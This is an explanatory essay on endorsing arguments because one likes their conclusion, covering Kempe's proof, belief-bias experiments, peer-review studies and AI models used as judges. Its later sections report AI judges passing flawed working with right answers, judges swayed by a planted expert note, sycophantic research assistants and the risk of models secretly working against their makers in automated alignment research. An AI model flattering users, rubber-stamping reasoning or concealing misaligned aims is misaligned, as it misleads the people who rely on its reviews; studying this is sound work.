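# Agreement without argument in AI-assisted research review

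## What an endorsement says about an argument

Agreement without argument means endorsing an argument because one already accepts its conclusion, regardless of the argument's quality. It can happen wherever people or AI systems judge reasoning, such as when referees assess a paper for a journal, a teacher or a program marks a proof, or a judge decides who won a debate. It does harm when readers take the approval as a sign that somebody tested the argument. Since the 1920s, psychologists have studied a related tendency, now called belief bias, in which people accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones, whatever their logic. AI models, which now do some of the reviewing, have a version of the same problem.

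### Kempe's proof

In 1879 the *American Journal of Mathematics* published a proof by Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians had discussed the conjecture since 1852, and at least one eminent supporter of Kempe's paper, Arthur Cayley, already believed it. Cayley's short note *On the Colouring of Maps*, from the same year, called the statement a "theorem", although he had no general proof. He had taught Kempe at Cambridge, and according to *The four colour theorem*, a page on the MacTutor history of mathematics website, he suggested sending the proof to the journal. A mathematician named Story read the paper before publication, simplified it in places, and presented the result to a scientific meeting at Johns Hopkins University. Kempe received great acclaim and became a Fellow of the Royal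 Society.

Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem was wrong. He supposed that some maps need five colours, and took such a map with the fewest countries. He showed, correctly, that it must contain a country with at most five neighbours. Four colours are enough for the map without that country, so he then had to put it back and find a colour for it. If it has two or three neighbours, one of the four colours is always free.

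When a country had four neighbours, coloured red, yellow, green and blue in order, Kempe followed every chain of red and green countries leading from the red neighbour. If no chain reached the green neighbour, he swapped red and green along the chains, which freed red for the country. If one did, it separated the yellow neighbour from the blue one, so he could free a colour by swapping yellow and blue instead. For a country with five neighbours, Kempe made two swaps at once. Wilson (2016) explains in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* that this is invalid in general, because either swap is fine alone but the first can break the chain that made the second safe.

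Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, pointed this out in 1890, eleven years after publication. He also kept enough of the method to prove that five colours always suffice. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four suffice, using many of Kempe's ideas and 1,200 hours of computer time.

The approval of 1879 was not evidence of a valid proof, since the proof was flawed. The truth of the theorem did not make the proof valid, and may even have made the error harder to find. A counterexample can expose a false theorem, but no map needs five colours, so the only way to find the error was to read the argument. The approval also can't show that belief in the conjecture caused the oversight. MacTutor does not record what Story thought of the conjecture beforehand, and Story evidently read closely enough to simplify parts of the proof. The error is subtle, and a sceptic might have missed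 it too.

### What a "yes" can mean

An evaluator, meaning any person or AI system that judges an argument, proof, paper or answer, could have accepted Kempe's proof for several reasons. The evaluator might have believed, correctly, that four colours are enough, or, incorrectly, that Kempe's reasoning establishes it. Or the evaluator might have noticed only that Kempe reached the answer the evaluator would have given. A bare "accept" does not distinguish between these reasons, and an author who receives one will naturally assume that the evaluator found the reasoning sound.

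A reviewer who solves a problem independently and gets the same answer as the argument under review has checked the conclusion, but can easily mistake this for checking the reasoning. For example, a teacher works through an exercise, gets 42, sees 42 at the bottom of the pupil's page and ticks the lines above it. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes AI models that do the same. They solve the problem themselves, confirm the answer, and then approve flawed steps leading to it.

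Good arguments, meaning those whose evidence and reasoning support the conclusion as strongly as they claim, lead to true conclusions more often than bad ones do. So it is reasonable to give the conclusion some weight when judging an argument. A reader who sees a proof that 1 equals 2 is right to suspect an error before finding it, and a believable conclusion is likewise weak evidence that nothing went badly wrong. But an evaluator who passes on a verdict based on the conclusion can mislead readers. Suppose everybody knows that an expert thinks a claim is true, which is some evidence for the claim. If the expert then approves a paper for the claim because of that same opinion, readers learn nothing new, but they now count the opinion twice, once as the expert's view and once as confirmation of the paper.

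This is why the definition depends on the argument's quality and not on whether the conclusion is true. An endorsement is agreement without argument if the evaluator would have given the same verdict to a worse argument for the same conclusion because of prior belief (what the evaluator thought of the conclusion before reading). Several other things look the same to an outside observer.

Sycophancy is an AI model's agreement with the views of the person it is talking to. Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou, writing in The Scholarly Kitchen in September 2026, describe how AI research assistants that remember their users drift into it, choosing evidence and caveats according to a frame learned from the user. One remedy they suggest is for users to ask their question before revealing which result they favour. That is sensible advice against sycophancy, but it does nothing about a conclusion the model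 would have favoured anyway. A model can also go wrong when there is no user opinion to agree with. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. With the image, question and answer held fixed, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted the models' judgments about as much, on average, as a deliberate attempt at persuasion.

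It is harder to tell whether someone endorsed a flawed argument out of carelessness or because they liked its conclusion, since a careless evaluator misses faults whatever the conclusion. In 2025 a paper called "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" circulated widely as a rebuttal of Apple research that was critical of AI reasoning. Alex Lawsen had written it partly with the AI model Claude 4 Opus. According to The Decoder's *AI response paper was just a joke*, he meant it as a joke and it was full of errors. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Gary Marcus attributed its success to AI enthusiasts wanting a way to cope with Apple's findings. He may be right, but people often share papers they haven't opened, so the episode alone doesn't show whether these readers were wishful or careless. To find out, one would need to know how the same people treated an equally bad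 paper that supported Apple's side.

An evaluator who already believes a conclusion can still check the argument properly and approve it, and it would be absurd to disqualify everyone who holds a view. But the check matters only if it could have changed the verdict. Evaluators sometimes look at the right evidence and then set it aside. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which an AI judge had access to the computer system it was assessing. The task was to move a database of 200 rows, and the judge confirmed that every row had moved. It failed the run anyway, because a false note from a supposed expert had led it to expect a failure. It gave a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 when the same judge didn't see the note. The expectation came from outside rather than from the judge's own belief, so this is a related problem, not the same one. It still shows that a record of checking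 doesn't prove the check affected the verdict.

### Putting a number on it

How much a "yes" is worth depends on how often the evaluator would say it to a good argument and how often to a flawed one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(yes | good) ÷ P(yes | flawed)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(yes | good) is the probability of an endorsement given that the argument is good. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form if one works with odds. The odds that the argument is good, after hearing the yes, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

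P(good | yes) ÷ P(flawed | yes) = (P(good) ÷ P(flawed)) × likelihood ratio

An endorsement is evidence that an argument is good only if the evaluator endorses good arguments more often than flawed ones. Suppose an editor thinks half the arguments that arrive are good, so the odds that any one of them is good are 1 to 1. If an evaluator endorses 80% of good arguments and 20% of flawed ones, the ratio of those rates is 4, and an endorsement raises the odds to 4 to 1, or an 80% probability. If the evaluator endorses 80% of both, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1, even if the evaluator is an expert who has read every line.

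A ratio of 1 has many possible causes, including an evaluator who decides by coin toss. Detecting agreement without argument requires calculating the ratio separately for conclusions the evaluator believes and conclusions the evaluator doubts. Carelessness lowers both ratios, while agreement without argument mainly lowers the ratio for conclusions the evaluator believes.

### Cigarettes and police dogs

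*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports one of the cleanest experiments for making that comparison. The experiment tested students at Plymouth Polytechnic on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion that relate three categories of thing. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, even if the premises are in fact false.

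One of their arguments, lightly reworded, is valid: "No cigarettes are cheap; some addictive things are cheap; so some addictive things are not cigarettes." The conclusion follows because the cheap addictive things can't be cigarettes. Exchanging the two categories in the premises but keeping the conclusion makes the argument invalid: "No addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are cheap; so some addictive things are not cigarettes." The conclusion is as believable as before, but it no longer follows, because the premises could be true even if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes. The new premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which hardly anybody believes.

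The design therefore had a good and a flawed argument for each conclusion, believable or not. The students mostly met the syllogisms inside short passages written like news articles, on subjects such as police dogs or aid to poor countries. The instructions told them to assume that everything in the passage was true and to say yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Three experiments, with 24, 64 and 32 students, gave these rates of acceptance:

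| Conclusion | Argument | First experiment | Second | Third | Average, weighted by participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believable | Valid | 92% | 86% | 91% | 89% |
| Believable | Invalid | 92% | 66% | 67% | 71% |
| Unbelievable | Valid | 46% | 62% | 53% | 56% |
| Unbelievable | Invalid | 8% | 13% | 6% | 10% |

A student's acceptance of an argument is weaker evidence that the argument is valid when the conclusion is believable. Using the average acceptance rates, the likelihood ratio is 89 ÷ 71, or about 1.25, for believable conclusions and 56 ÷ 10, or 5.6, for unbelievable ones. Acceptance would therefore raise a 50% chance that the argument is valid to 56% in the first case and 85% in the second. In the first experiment, students accepted valid and invalid arguments with believable conclusions equally often, so the ratio was exactly 1 and their acceptance provided no evidence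 of validity.

The doubters' ratio of 5.6 is imprecise because it is based on so few mistakes. The 8% in the first experiment represents two students, and the ratio ranges from about 5 to about 9 across the three experiments. A ratio of 5.6 also doesn't make a doubter's yes conclusive. If only one argument in ten were valid, a doubter's yes would raise the chance that an argument is valid from 10% to 38%.

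Believers rejected 11% of the valid arguments and 29% of the invalid ones, so if an argument is equally likely to be valid or invalid, a believer's rejection lowers the probability that it is valid from 50% to slightly under 30%. A doubter's rejection lowers it only to about a third, because doubters also reject many valid arguments. An editor should give a believer's report more weight when it is negative.

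Reading the argument was clearly not enough to keep belief out of students' verdicts. Evans and colleagues considered whether students had accepted believable conclusions without checking the argument, and compared this to a 1979 experiment in which people took studies that agreed with them at face value and picked holes in the others. But their recordings of students explaining their answers or thinking aloud don't fit that explanation very well. Students who were thinking aloud ignored the premises altogether on 43% of the believable problems and 38% of the unbelievable ones, a difference far too small to account for the table. When the argument was invalid and the conclusion believable, students who never mentioned the premises accepted it 73% of the time, and those who started from the conclusion and went on to the premises accepted it 78% of the time. Those who began with the premises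 and reasoned forward did better, but still accepted it 54% of the time, though all these groups were small.

The paper leans towards other explanations. One is that people have trouble with the idea of logical necessity, so they accept a plainly true conclusion because the premises don't contradict it. Another is that the unbelievable conclusions were only mildly unbelievable, which would have weakened the tendency to reject them. The data could not decide between these explanations. The recordings do suggest that some students made up their minds first and found reasons later, often by citing irrelevant information. Referees may do the same, so a long and confident report is not necessarily evidence of a careful check.

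Later work has changed the interpretation more than the numbers. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 studies with 993 participants and used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. It found that believable conclusions do not, in general, make people worse at telling valid from invalid arguments, though this varies with reasoning ability. People are mainly readier to say "valid" when they believe the conclusion. Their verdict is still weaker evidence that the argument is valid, but the bias may be correctable, since they may still be able to tell the arguments apart. *In two minds*, a review Evans wrote twenty years after the experiments, reports that strong instructions to judge by logic alone reduce the bias but do not remove it.

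The figure of 1.25 comes from students with no training in logic judging syllogisms, so it shouldn't be applied to journal referees judging papers. The same method can still be used to study peer review, by giving evaluators good and flawed arguments for the same conclusion and comparing how often they endorse each.

### Language models as evaluators

A large language model is a program that developers train on a huge amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. They then train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that score well with people or automatic graders. Some claims appear in the text far more often than their denials, so the model learns to treat "smoking causes cancer" as more likely than the opposite, without anyone typing in a list of beliefs. When asked whether a claim is true, a model will often give much the same answer each time. Here, "prior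 belief" means only that tendency, and the term leaves open whether a model is ever convinced of anything the way a person is.

These leanings can affect judgments of logic. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, examined the internal activity of ten models as they judged syllogisms and simple factual statements. The pattern that separated "valid" from "invalid" was similar to the one that separated "true" from "false", and adding the "true" pattern could change a model's judgment of an argument's validity. Having the models reason step by step before answering greatly reduced the bias.

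According to *Grounded but Not Immune*, models are the standard judges for open-ended tasks, where no answer key exists. They also supply ratings for training other models, so a mistaken endorsement can become a habit in the trained model. Using models to evaluate research papers is newer. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, a project drawing on expert evaluations from the Unjournal, compares the models' assessments with those of human experts and examines whether models are good at spotting errors. Automated evaluation is attractive because it could free up scientific resources, and the project cites a figure of perhaps $1.5 billion a year in the United States alone.

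### Where nobody can test the conclusion

In much of science a bad endorsement does limited damage, because sooner or later somebody uses the result and it fails. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled, and describes it as widely accepted despite a lack of supporting evidence. That is a little unfair to the physicists, since the other waves they knew all travelled through something, but Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 did correct the mistake.

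The essay is about alignment research, which tries to make sure that AI systems do what their developers intend. Some developers hope to hand much of this research to AI agents. Such a programme would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is not secretly working against its makers. There is no safe way to test that estimate directly, because doing so would mean releasing the model and seeing what happens. The assessment therefore depends on judgments about what indirect evidence means, and reviewers can agree on those judgments and still be wrong. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay by Joe Carlsmith that is more hopeful overall, draws a similar line. Carlsmith is optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, but says that how to evaluate the rest is a problem that still needs a solution.

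The syllogisms help explain why this problem is worse when a belief is widely held. If nearly everyone qualified to review an argument already accepts its conclusion, nearly every endorsement comes from a believer, and there may be no doubter whose endorsement would be more informative. AI-written research adds to the problem because, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out, training on human approval leaves behind the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Such training raises the rate at which reviewers endorse flawed arguments, and if they already endorse close to 100% of good ones, the likelihood ratio can only fall. If the flawed argument is in a safety assessment, the first sign of the mistake could come after the model is in use.

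## Referees who judge the same study by its result

The students who judged syllogisms had no training in logic, and a referee might fairly claim to do better. Referees are easy to test because a paper's methods section, which describes whom the researchers studied, what they did and what they measured, can read exactly the same whichever way the experiment came out. An experimenter can therefore attach opposite results to one methods section, send each version to different referees, and compare their marks for the method.

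### An accidental error

*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) reports what was apparently the first controlled experiment of this kind. Mahoney chose 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviour modification, the use of rewards to change what people do. Other psychologists had recently argued that rewards can backfire, so that a child who wins prizes for doing puzzles may lose interest in puzzles once the prizes stop. Almost all behaviourists denied this.

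The manuscript described an invented experiment on this question. For four weeks, some preschool children won toys for solving more puzzles, while others got the same puzzles but no prizes. After a six-week break, the children could play with the puzzles again, this time without prizes. In one version, the children who had won prizes stayed keener than the others. Mahoney made the opposite version by swapping the labels and data of two curves. Another group of referees received no results, on the pretext that the rest of the paper was still in preparation. The last two groups received ambiguous data, one with a discussion claiming that rewards were harmless and the other with a discussion claiming that they did damage.

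Referees returned sixty-seven reviews. On the 0 to 6 scale below, a recommendation of 0 means "reject", 2 "accept with major revisions", 4 "accept with minor revisions" and 6 "accept".

| Version | Reviews | Methods rating | Recommendation | Noticed an accidental error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results favour rewards | 12 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results count against rewards | 14 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
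| No results | 14 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous results, discussion favours rewards | 13 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous results, discussion opposes rewards | 14 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Referees rated the same method 4.2 when the results suited behaviourists and 2.4 when they didn't. Their ratings of the topic's relevance hardly differed (5.2 and 4.9), so they were not just marking down everything in a paper they disliked. One referee who read the favourable version found "little to criticize", while another who read the unfavourable version saw "so many problems" that it was hard to know where to begin.

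The last column of the table shows how many referees noticed a typing error in the manuscript. It said that the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results then showed data for twelve. Three of the 12 referees who read favourable results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who read unfavourable ones. This is better evidence than the ratings, because the error was definitely there, whereas a rating is a matter of opinion.

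The evidence also comes from only 26 people. If one more referee in the favourable group had spotted the error, the difference in detection rates would no longer have been statistically significant (too large to put down easily to chance). The difference in methods ratings was significant when Mahoney compared the favourable and unfavourable versions directly, but not in a test across all five groups. The paper's confidence intervals don't help in judging the size of the effect, because each is mistakenly centred on the test statistic instead of the difference between the ratings.

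Referees rated both ambiguous versions poorly and did not prefer the one whose discussion took their side, as they should have if they were simply rewarding agreement. Some of what Mahoney measured may therefore be a dislike of messy data. Fewer referees noticed the error when the discussion opposed their view than when it supported it, though the groups are too small to make much of this.

Referees also barely agreed with one another about the method. They predicted that agreement between their methods ratings would be 0.69, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, but it was 0.03. Even without any bias, an editor could have learned very little about the method from their ratings.

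Retellings tend to exaggerate the result. The textbook chapter *Can you trust the published literature?* reports that referees recommended rejecting otherwise identical manuscripts when the results were negative. The average recommendation for those manuscripts was actually 1.8, which is closest to "accept with major revisions". The chapter also suggests that Mahoney's trouble publishing the study may be another example of the bias.

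### Parapsychologists, sceptics and surgeons

Mahoney inferred the referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for. For a 1993 paper on prior beliefs and judgments of evidence quality, Jonathan Koehler chose people whose views were in less doubt. He wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics of extrasensory perception, according to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, a blog post about the paper (Ersby, 2013). He asked each of them to judge a hypothetical but typical ganzfeld experiment, in which a "receiver" in mild sensory deprivation tries to identify a picture that a "sender" elsewhere is concentrating on.

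Koehler varied both the result and the quality of the experiment. The better versions had sounder methods for randomising the pictures, keeping sender and receiver apart, and keeping the right answer from the judges. Parapsychologists and sceptics both gave higher ratings to experiments whose results supported their own view. In a review of this literature, *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, MacCoun (1998) adds that the effect was stronger among the sceptics, though Ersby notes that this difference was only marginally significant. The response rate was 38% among the parapsychologists and 30% among the sceptics, so the comparison included about 39 sceptics, or roughly ten for each combination of quality and result.

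The written comments may be more worrying than the ratings, because an editor would have had trouble using them to tell the well-designed experiments from the poor ones. Most comments were negative, and the well-designed experiments did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than the poor ones. Sceptics criticised the better design less, but parapsychologists criticised both about equally.

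In a companion study, Koehler gave graduate students in the sciences weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then showed them research of high or low quality. They too preferred research that agreed with them, and more so when their beliefs were strong. In both studies, the effect was bigger on general ratings, such as overall methodological quality, than on specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. So it may help to ask referees specific questions.

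The largest of the three experiments, by Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues, involved 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes the design. Reviewers received one of two versions of a randomised trial, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Emerson and colleagues had made up the trial and planted the same errors in both versions. They reported these results:

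| | Positive version | No-difference version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers recommending publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average score for the identical methods section, out of 10 | 8.24 | 7.53 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.41 | 0.85 |

The gap in methods scores is modest, about 0.7 of a point, but reviewers of the positive version found fewer than half as many errors as reviewers of the other version. Even those reviewers averaged less than one error each, so when a reviewer of either version found no errors, that was poor evidence that the paper had none.

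The orthopaedic trial is less informative about reviewers' beliefs. Emerson and colleagues compared a positive finding with a null one, and a reviewer can prefer positive findings without having an opinion on the treatment. Reviewers can also have a legitimate worry about null findings, because a study that is too small or too sloppy will often miss a real difference. That worry could justify checking the null version more closely, but it doesn't excuse reviewers of the positive version for missing errors.

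Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, tested the role of belief more directly by asking 94 participants what they thought a study would find before they read it. Participants rated the method more highly when the results matched their expectations. There is less evidence from real reviewing. Discover, a science magazine, covered a field experiment that used dummy submissions and was preregistered, meaning the researchers had fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The article noted that the few earlier experiments with similar designs, including a 1982 one at a psychology journal and the orthopaedic trial, generally found larger effects. Early, small experiments often overstate an effect, so the direction of the bias seems more certain than its size.

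### The case for doubting a surprising study

But a scientist may reasonably suspect a study because its result is surprising, just as a reader may suspect a proof that 1 equals 2 before finding the error. Keith Stanovich, a psychologist who has spent years studying this kind of bias, makes that case in Quillette's *The Bias that Divides Us* (2020). Scientists routinely use the gap between the data they expected and the data they got to estimate how far to trust the source, and Stanovich thinks they are right to.

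Koehler made the argument formally, and concluded that the pattern in his own experiments might be defensible. Put informally, it has four premises:

1. The reader isn't certain how well the authors ran the study. Methods sections leave things out, and authors don't always do what they say they did.
2. Well-run studies get the right answer more often than badly run ones.
3. Before seeing the result, the reader has reason to think one answer more likely than the other.
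4. Whether the authors ran the study well has nothing to do with which answer is true.

An expected result should therefore raise the reader's confidence in the method, and an unexpected one should lower it. As a made-up example, suppose a reader is 90% sure that a treatment works and thinks any given trial has a 50% chance of being well run. A well-run trial gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a badly run one gets it 50% of the time.

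A well-run trial will then find that the treatment works with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The first product is the case where the treatment works and the trial detects it, and the second is the case where it doesn't work and the trial gets it wrong. A badly run trial finds that the treatment works with probability 0.5. As the two kinds of trial are equally common, Bayes' rule gives:

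P(well run | trial says it works) = 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.50) = 62%

P(well run | trial says it doesn't) = 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.50) = 26%

The reader started at 50% and has moved up to 62% or down to 26%, depending on the result, without finding anything new in the methods section. A reader who was 90% sure that the treatment fails would do the reverse. Both would be reasoning correctly, and they would disagree about the same text, much as Mahoney's referees did. A reader with no opinion on whether the treatment works would stay at 50% whatever the result.

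The calculation also predicts that stronger beliefs produce bigger effects. At 99.9% certainty, an unwelcome result cuts the chance that the trial was well run to about 17%. This prediction fits the students in Koehler's companion study, and it would also fit the sceptics if the difference between them and the parapsychologists is real. Sceptics of telepathy have strong reasons from physics for their view, and if they are right, nearly every positive ganzfeld result must come from chance or a mistake.

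In *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (1999), the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green applied this reasoning to an experiment often cited as proof of irrationality. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed two fictitious studies to 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. One study found that the penalty deters murder and the other found that it doesn't. One method compared different states and the other compared the same states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the experimenters varied which method went with which result. Students on each side preferred the study that agreed with them, regardless of its method. Gerber and Green replied that Bayesian readers may do this too, since people who start from different beliefs can reasonably differ about how convincing a study is.

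The simple Bayesian readers in the example should still move in the same direction. If the trial finds that the treatment doesn't work, the reader who was 90% sure that it does should drop to 79%, and one who thought the chance was only 10% should drop to about 5%. Lord and colleagues' students instead reported moving apart, with each side becoming more extreme. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that some such polarisation is consistent with correct updating, if people differ in other beliefs that affect what the data mean. Polarisation may also not be very common. MacCoun found strong support for the biased ratings but only weak support for polarisation, which in several later studies appeared only when people described how their own views had changed.

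### Looking harder at unwelcome results

The argument so far explains the lower ratings, but not why Mahoney's referees were more likely to notice an impossible number of children when they disliked the result. The defence therefore requires the further claim that it is reasonable to search unwelcome studies harder for mistakes.

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, tested whether people do search harder. In their first experiment, 54 students rated short arguments for and against positions on seven issues, such as abolishing the death penalty. The experimenters already knew the students' opinions on these issues. The instructions stressed that an argument's strength is separate from whether you accept its conclusion. Even so, as predicted, students took longer over arguments they disagreed with, produced more thoughts about them (mostly rebuttals),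 and rated them weaker.

Edwards and Smith then argue that this was mostly not irrational. Looking for a fallacy takes effort, so it makes sense to look where one is likely. If a reader has good grounds for doubting a conclusion, an argument for it probably contains a mistake. A social psychologist whose experiment fails to show a well-established effect will examine the procedure closely to find out what went wrong, but will move on to the next study if the effect appears.

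The philosopher Thomas Kelly offers a second defence in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*. He imagines Cebes, one of Socrates' companions, hearing an argument that human beings have immortal souls, which Cebes doesn't believe. Cebes could reason that the conclusion is false, so the argument must have a flaw somewhere, and stop listening. Or he could take his disbelief as a reason to look closely, and find a real equivocation that he would otherwise have missed. In both cases he rejects the argument because of what he already believed. But in the second case he can point to the equivocation, which is as good a reason to reject the argument as it would be if someone who believed in immortal souls had pointed it out.

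Kelly thinks dismissing an argument unread is sometimes acceptable. Zeno's contemporaries were entitled to reject his proofs that nothing moves, even if none of them could say where the proofs failed. But a general policy of dismissing arguments unread makes a person's beliefs depend on the order in which the evidence arrived. Someone who consults two equally reliable authorities with opposite views will side with the first and have an excuse for ignoring the second.

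Kelly extends the point to explanations. Suppose one state has the death penalty and a lower murder rate than its neighbour. Someone who believes the death penalty deters murder will probably credit it for the difference. A doubter is more likely to look for another explanation, and may find a good one, such as a difference in policing. The doubter is then right to be less persuaded by the figures than the believer, who never thought of that explanation.

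A critical report on an unwelcome paper can therefore be sound, and an editor shouldn't throw it out because its writer was hostile. Referees are more likely to let errors pass in papers they like. Of Mahoney's referees, 75% of those who read favourable results said nothing about the impossible number of children, against 29% of those who read unfavourable ones. Assuming that nobody would complain of that error in a paper without it, a referee in the first group is only 1.3 times as likely to be silent when the error is absent as when it is present, compared with 3.5 times in the second group. A journal whose referees save their close reading for surprising papers will publish more unnoticed errors in papers that confirm what they think, although the habit may be efficient for one busy reader.

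### Where the defence runs out

Premise 3 requires the reader to have a reason for the belief. Stanovich, in Quillette, separates beliefs that earlier evidence supports from convictions, which people hold because they want them to be true. A professor who knows the evidence that intelligence is partly heritable, but wishes it weren't, may use that evidence, but not the wish, to judge a new study. Edwards and Smith accept the same limit. They doubt that most people reach their views on abortion or gay rights by weighing evidence. They also noticed that participants often repeated one counterargument in different words, which doesn't strengthen the case against a conclusion.

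*Of preferences and priors* describes an attempt to separate the influence of prior belief from that of preference. Some participants judged a study's quality before learning whether its result suited their politics, which gave an impartial benchmark, and others judged it afterwards. Partisans' prior beliefs and their preferences about what was true independently biased their ratings. The Bayesian defence might justify the effect of belief, but it can't justify the effect of preference. However, the participants were political partisans, and referees in a less contentious field may have less at stake.

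MacCoun describes a 1985 follow-up by Lord and colleagues, in which telling people to be unbiased did not help, but asking them to consider how they would have judged the study if it had come out the other way eliminated the effect. This counts against the defence, because someone who had marked a study down for its improbable result would still find the result improbable after being asked the question. It looks more as though people had applied different standards without realising it, and stopped when they noticed.

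A cautious editor might offer a different excuse, that publishing a false and surprising claim does more harm than rejecting a true one. MacCoun gives the standard formula for how sure one should be before accepting a claim:

threshold = cost of a false acceptance ÷ (cost of a false acceptance + cost of a false rejection)

If a false acceptance is three times as bad as a false rejection, the editor should accept the claim only when at least 75% sure of it. That is a good reason to reject one paper and accept another with the same method. But as MacCoun points out, it justifies different decisions, not different judgments of how strong the evidence is. It gives a referee no reason to give the same methods section a 4.2 in one paper and a 2.4 in the other.

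### Counting a belief twice

Even a reader whose beliefs are well founded can go wrong by using a study to strengthen the same belief that shaped their reading of it. Lord, Ross and Lepper thought this was their students' main mistake, rather than judging the studies in the light of their beliefs. In a passage that MacCoun quotes, they wrote that "their sin lay in their readiness to use evidence to bolster" those beliefs.

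Before seeing the made-up trial's result, the reader thinks the trial is as likely to have been run well as badly. Its chance of getting the right answer is therefore 70%, halfway between 90% for a well-run trial and 50% for a badly run one. If the trial finds that the treatment works, the reader should multiply their prior odds of 9 to 1 that it does by 70 ÷ 30, which raises their confidence from 90% to 95.5%. If the trial finds the opposite, their confidence should fall to 79%.

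Now suppose the reader uses the result to rate the trial, then uses that rating to decide how much the result counts. A welcome trial is 62% likely to be well run, so the reader treats it as giving the right answer 75% of the time. An unwelcome one is only 26% likely to be well run, so the reader treats it as giving the right answer 61% of the time. Confidence then rises to 96.4% after the welcome result but falls only to 85% after the unwelcome one. Each rating was correct when the reader made it, but it already included the reader's prior belief, so multiplying by the prior odds counts that belief twice.

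The errors always favour what the reader already thought, so they add up. A reader who is 90% sure of a claim should still be 90% sure after reading one trial that supports it and another of the same design that contradicts it. A reader who uses the original 90% to rate both trials counts that belief twice and ends up at nearly 95%. After five such pairs the figure is 99.6%, although the evidence was balanced. An opponent who started at 10% and read the same ten trials in the same way would end up at 0.4%.

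Judging a study by its result can even create a belief where there was none. A reader with no opinion reads a trial in which the treatment works, and correctly raises their probability that it works from 50% to 70%. In the next trial, the treatment doesn't work. The reader now finds this slightly surprising, trusts the trial less because of it, and finishes at 54%. With the trials in the other order, the same reader would have finished at 46%. This is a mild form of the dependence on order that Kelly objects to in people who dismiss evidence outright.

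### What a referee's report adds

A careful reader can avoid the mistake by working out the effect of the result only once, using the rating from before they saw it. An editor usually can't do this with a referee's report, because the referee doesn't say how much of the verdict came from the method and how much from the result.

A referee reads the abstract of the made-up trial, sees that the treatment worked, and skips the methods section. The referee privately concludes that the trial is 62% likely to be well run, which is the right estimate given what the referee knows. The editor has read the same abstract and already reached 62% for the same reason. If the editor treats the referee's report as an independent check, the editor's estimate rises to 73%, even though nobody has read the methods.

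So the defence can work for readers but not for referees. Readers deciding what to believe should use everything they know, including how plausible the result is. Referees are supposed to tell the editor something the editor doesn't already know, and on the quality of a method that means what they found by examining it. If a result seems too surprising to be true, they should say so, and say separately whether they found a fault that would explain it. Koehler showed that the ratings might be rational, but he also gave arguments against running scientific judgment on Bayesian lines.

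Mahoney suggested having referees judge a study's relevance and method without seeing its results, as some journals now do with registered reports. This would remove the influence of the results, but he warned that it would not make referees agree, and that training them to agree might only give them the same prejudices. Some referees can judge the method separately from the results even when they see both. One of Mahoney's referees, who had received ambiguous data and a discussion critical of rewards, wrote "I find no fault in the method or data analysis" and had reservations only about the introduction and discussion.

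## AI models that pass bad reasoning when the answer is right

Some AI models that mark school mathematics give full marks to working that proves nothing, provided it ends in the right number. This is harder to excuse than a referee marking down a surprising study. Methods sections leave things out, but the steps in school mathematics are all on the page, and a marker can see whether each one follows from the last.

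Many of these are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. Developers train them mainly by rewarding them for reaching correct answers to problems. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Mingzhong Sun and colleagues asked whether models trained to find answers can also judge reasoning. They attribute many of the failures they found to answer confirmation bias, an AI model's tendency to pass flawed reasoning because the final answer matches the one it would give.

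### Right answers with spoiled working

Sun and colleagues took problems with known solutions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a harder set, along with newer material based on both. They spoiled the reasoning in one of four ways and kept the final answer:

- Missing premises (258 solutions): they deleted a fact from the problem, so that nobody could solve it, but the solution went on using that fact.
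- Shuffled reasoning (259): they put the steps in a random order.
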